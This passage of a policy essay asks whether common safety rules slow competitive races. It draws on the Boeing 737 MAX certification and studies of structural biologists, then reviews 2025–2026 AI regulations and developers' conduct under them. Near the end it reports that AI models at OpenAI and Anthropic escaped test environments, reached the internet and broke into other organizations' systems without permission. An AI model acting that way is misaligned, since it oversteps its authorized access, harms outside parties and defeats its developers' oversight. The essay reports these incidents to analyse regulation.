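The pressure also affected how much the rule required. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

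The rule also did not impose the same requirements on every aircraft. Newly certified designs have commonly had a central system for alerting the crew to faults since 1982, but the FAA let Boeing leave it out of the MAX because it accepted that installing one would be impractical and expensive. A company in a hurry had a reason to keep updating an old design, because an update could meet a lower standard.

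The FAA relied on Boeing employees to check much of the company's compliance. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it.

Boeing violated at least one requirement by knowingly delivering aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, which was part of the approved design. Better enforcement might have prevented that, but it would have done less about the canceled tests or the unreported simulator result, which broke no rule that the committee identified. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with regulations. The committee replied that if "a compliant airplane" could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed to be fixed.

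The investigation can't show how much of this the race caused. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after a disaster and looked at a single program, and Boeing would have wanted to save money even without a rival. Airbus was in the same race under similar rules, and the A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes, so racing under a shared minimum standard doesn't make such failures inevitable. Airbus was also ahead, and in the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can use its lead to be safer. But a single pair of companies is too little evidence to confirm that.

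Like Boeing, AI developers do much of their own testing and know far more about their products than their regulators do. But they may gain more from being first. Boeing came second and still sold more of the MAX than of any earlier jet, because airlines needed more aircraft than one company could build. Regulators also grounded the MAX for more than 18 months because of Boeing's mistakes. An AI developer might expect to escape such a penalty if investigators could not trace the harm to its system.

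### Biologists with a common disclosure rule

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured the effects of racing among scientists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Since about 1999, most journals have required these scientists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive scores every structure on objective quality measures, such as the level of detail in the data and how well the proposed structure fits the data. The deposit rule sets no minimum quality, so it resembles a law that makes AI developers publish their test results but lets them release the model whatever the results are.

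The first team to publish gets most of the credit. If a scientist expects competition, each extra month of work improves the structure but increases the risk that someone else will publish first. Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush their most important projects, because these attract the most rivals.

They tested this on 20,434 proteins, using the first structure deposited for each. They measured a protein's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, based on facts scientists would have known at the start, such as the protein's organism and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure with proteins at the 10th.

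Among ordinary laboratories, the chance that two teams were racing was about 6% for less important proteins and 10% for more important ones. Scientists spent about 1.8 years on the less important proteins and finished the more important ones about two and a half months sooner. The structures of the more important proteins were lower in quality by 0.7 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores usually vary.

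The quality gap shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of the molecules, which suggests that it isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to work on. The gap also appeared when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it does not arise only because careless scientists choose important proteins.

They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups deposit structures in the same archive but have much less to gain by being first. They publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists.

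This comparison comes close to testing the equalization argument, because both kinds of laboratory use the same archive and quality scores, but the structural-genomics groups compete for a smaller prize. Those groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. After subtracting the difference found in the structural-genomics groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on important proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

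| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and less important proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

The two kinds of team differ in more than their interest in being first. Structural-genomics groups had more people on each project and worked on simpler proteins. The quality of their work also fell by about 0.26 standard deviations as the importance of the protein rose. Either they also care somewhat about being first, or important proteins are harder in ways the controls don't account for.

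Hill and Stein's most direct comparison, between structures that had actually been in a race and those that had not, is less conclusive. The raced structures took about five months less, but their quality was not clearly lower. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, which actual races measure poorly. The last row of the table therefore compares human proteins with others. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, and they are slightly less complex, so complexity should not explain their lower quality. But the estimate assumes that human proteins differ in quality from others only because of competition.

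A survey experiment avoided some of these problems by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how long they would spend finishing an imaginary project. Those told that a rival team was unlikely said 17 months, and those told that one was likely said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. Competition also shortened the planned time in every other field they surveyed, with 8,237 responses in all.

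In the survey, competition cut project time by about a third but barely changed the list of checks. A regulator who counted only completed checks would miss most of the difference. AI developers' safety reports could have the same weakness if they listed the tests but not how long the testers had.

The prize in these races is also modest. An earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that the winner gets more attention but does not take everything. Teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If a moderate advantage is enough to make scientists rush when everyone can see the quality of their work, disclosure alone is unlikely to stop AI developers from rushing for a larger one.

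A minimum quality standard might have worked better than disclosure. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories are not detailed enough for one common approach to designing drugs. Requiring that much detail would have improved the worst structures, although scientists could still have rushed to meet the standard first.

Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered about 75% of the quality lost to competition, though the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. These repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires a new experiment. Their estimates of the total cost range from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI developer can also fix an ordinary flaw after release, often faster than that, but a catastrophe might leave nobody able to fix anything.

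### What do the AI rules make equal?

AI developers share several rules, but none of them limits the pace of capability research.

| Rule | What it makes equal | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties to test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Can delay a release in Europe |
| California's SB 53 | Duties to publish a safety policy, follow it and report incidents | None directly |
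| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from January 2027 | None directly |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Government access before release, for companies that agree | Up to 30 days before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, audits and board oversight, for companies that keep their word | None directly |

The EU AI Act is the closest existing rule to a safety floor. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks to society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

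The Act doesn't define how safe a model must be. Under a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply, each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge. Developers should also give evaluators enough time, and the code lists 20 business days as an example of what is usually adequate. A developer can train its next model during this period, as it can during other waits before release.

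California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and fines them if they don't follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These requirements are the same for every large developer, but each writes its own policy, so their safety standards can differ. A developer can also weaken its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

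New York's legislature passed a stronger rule, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended law dropped the ban. It takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how developers behave under it.

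These laws mostly impose fixed costs, which don't change a developer's best speed in the lottery contest. The cost of complying with the EU's rules depends more on speed, because each new model needs its own evaluation.

The US executive order of June 2026 deals directly with time, but only before release. It encourages developers of the most advanced models to give the government 30 days of access before public release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. The order also forbids federal agencies to require a license or advance approval. The access is meant for finding and repairing flaws before release, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

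Thirty days of government access doesn't have to delay a release if the developer already needs a month for its own tests, because the government can test at the same time. Otherwise, the month delays sales but not research.

An earlier version of the order would have asked for a 90-day wait. The administration dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation. If every leading developer had taken part, the longer wait would have delayed them all equally, so under the equalization argument they would have had little reason to object. However, Defense One does not report which companies complained or whether the wait was their main concern. They may also have worried about developers that would not take part.

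The government has kept the details of this system confidential. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations asked the president to make them public. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies strengthen their position. The secrecy also makes it hard for a smaller rival to judge whether the same rule applies to everyone.

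Representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

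The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make developers' safety work more alike. They did not agree to limit speed, and Gan predicted that the accord would not slow the race. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

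### Did developers slow down or test more?

It is too early to measure the effects of these rules. Most have been in force for less than a year, several are voluntary, and none equalizes all the costs of safety. Over the same period, developers have also gained better chips, more money and more capable AI research assistants. All the leading Western developers face much the same rules, so there is no comparable group without them. At most, the developers' conduct can show whether these common rules have been enough to stop the race.

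Shared rules don't seem to have slowed AI developers down. OpenAI took 126 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, its next model to top Epoch AI's index, but only 84 days to go from there to GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, after California's law had taken effect. Two intervals are weak evidence, especially as a company can divide the same progress into more releases. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026 is more informative. The EU's duties and California's law were both in force by then, and they had not prevented a large acceleration at one of the leading companies.

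Less is known about testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months. Competition may explain the change, but better tools could also have made testing faster. Cloutier and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic's Mythos shows that months could still pass between training and general release in 2026, but it doesn't show how much of that time went to testing.

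Before the law required developers to publish safety information on time, they sometimes published it late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short document about the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. California law now prohibits large developers from releasing a frontier model there without a report. This removes any advantage from skipping the report, but a company can comply without spending more time on safety testing.

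Compliance is harder to judge when a company wrote the policy itself. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required. OpenAI said the group had misread the policy, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods. The dispute shows how a developer under pressure might have room to interpret its own standard, much as Boeing did when it described MCAS as part of an older system.

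The most serious known failures of 2026 happened before release. That summer, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Mascellino reports that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

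A month of government access just before release would have come too late to prevent these accidents. The accord is better suited to preventing them, since it covers training and calls on companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems. But it came after the incidents, and auditors can help only if managers act on what they find. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This does not prove that competition was the reason.

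### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety policies refer to their competitors. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

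Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had a similar effect without mentioning an adjustment. Its highest risk category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same outcome, Meta could argue that its own model no longer did so uniquely. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that the value of one developer's precautions depends on whether others take them too.

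These clauses support the premise of the equalization argument. Developers at least want the freedom to relax their safeguards when rivals are less careful, and a binding minimum standard would give them less reason to use it. If no competitor could legally release a high-risk system without strong safeguards, OpenAI's condition would never be met. Existing laws don't set such a standard. Less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training dangerous models. The law requires a developer to explain such a change but not to keep the original promise.

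OpenAI's and Meta's clauses concern safeguards rather than speed. Anthropic's new policy did address speed. According to Time, the company promised to delay development if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly. A floor would not necessarily make the promise apply more often. If it let rivals' models become as capable as Anthropic's, the promise would apply less often, because Anthropic would be leading less often.

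### Restraint that no law required

Developers have sometimes held back without a common rule. OpenAI paused training after the July escape, and Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may protect managers from some pressure from public investors, but it does not leave OpenAI short of money to race. Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time. On the day it signed the accord, OpenAI also introduced a wide range of products designed to act more independently.

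Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clearer case of caution before an accident. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their systems first. California's law would have required Anthropic to report on the model's risks, but not to restrict access.

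The restriction cost Anthropic sales, so it counts against the view that developers in a race never do more than the law requires. It probably did less harm to the company's position in the race, because Anthropic could still use the model for its own research and rivals had little chance to distill it. The restriction also did not last long. In June, Anthropic released Fable, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards.

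How much time one company can give defenders in this way depends on how soon its rivals catch up. Klare writes that experts soon realized other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long. Once rivals had them, keeping Mythos restricted would have protected people less. A common rule could have given defenders more time by requiring every developer to offer such a model to them first, but it would not have changed who built the next one or how soon.
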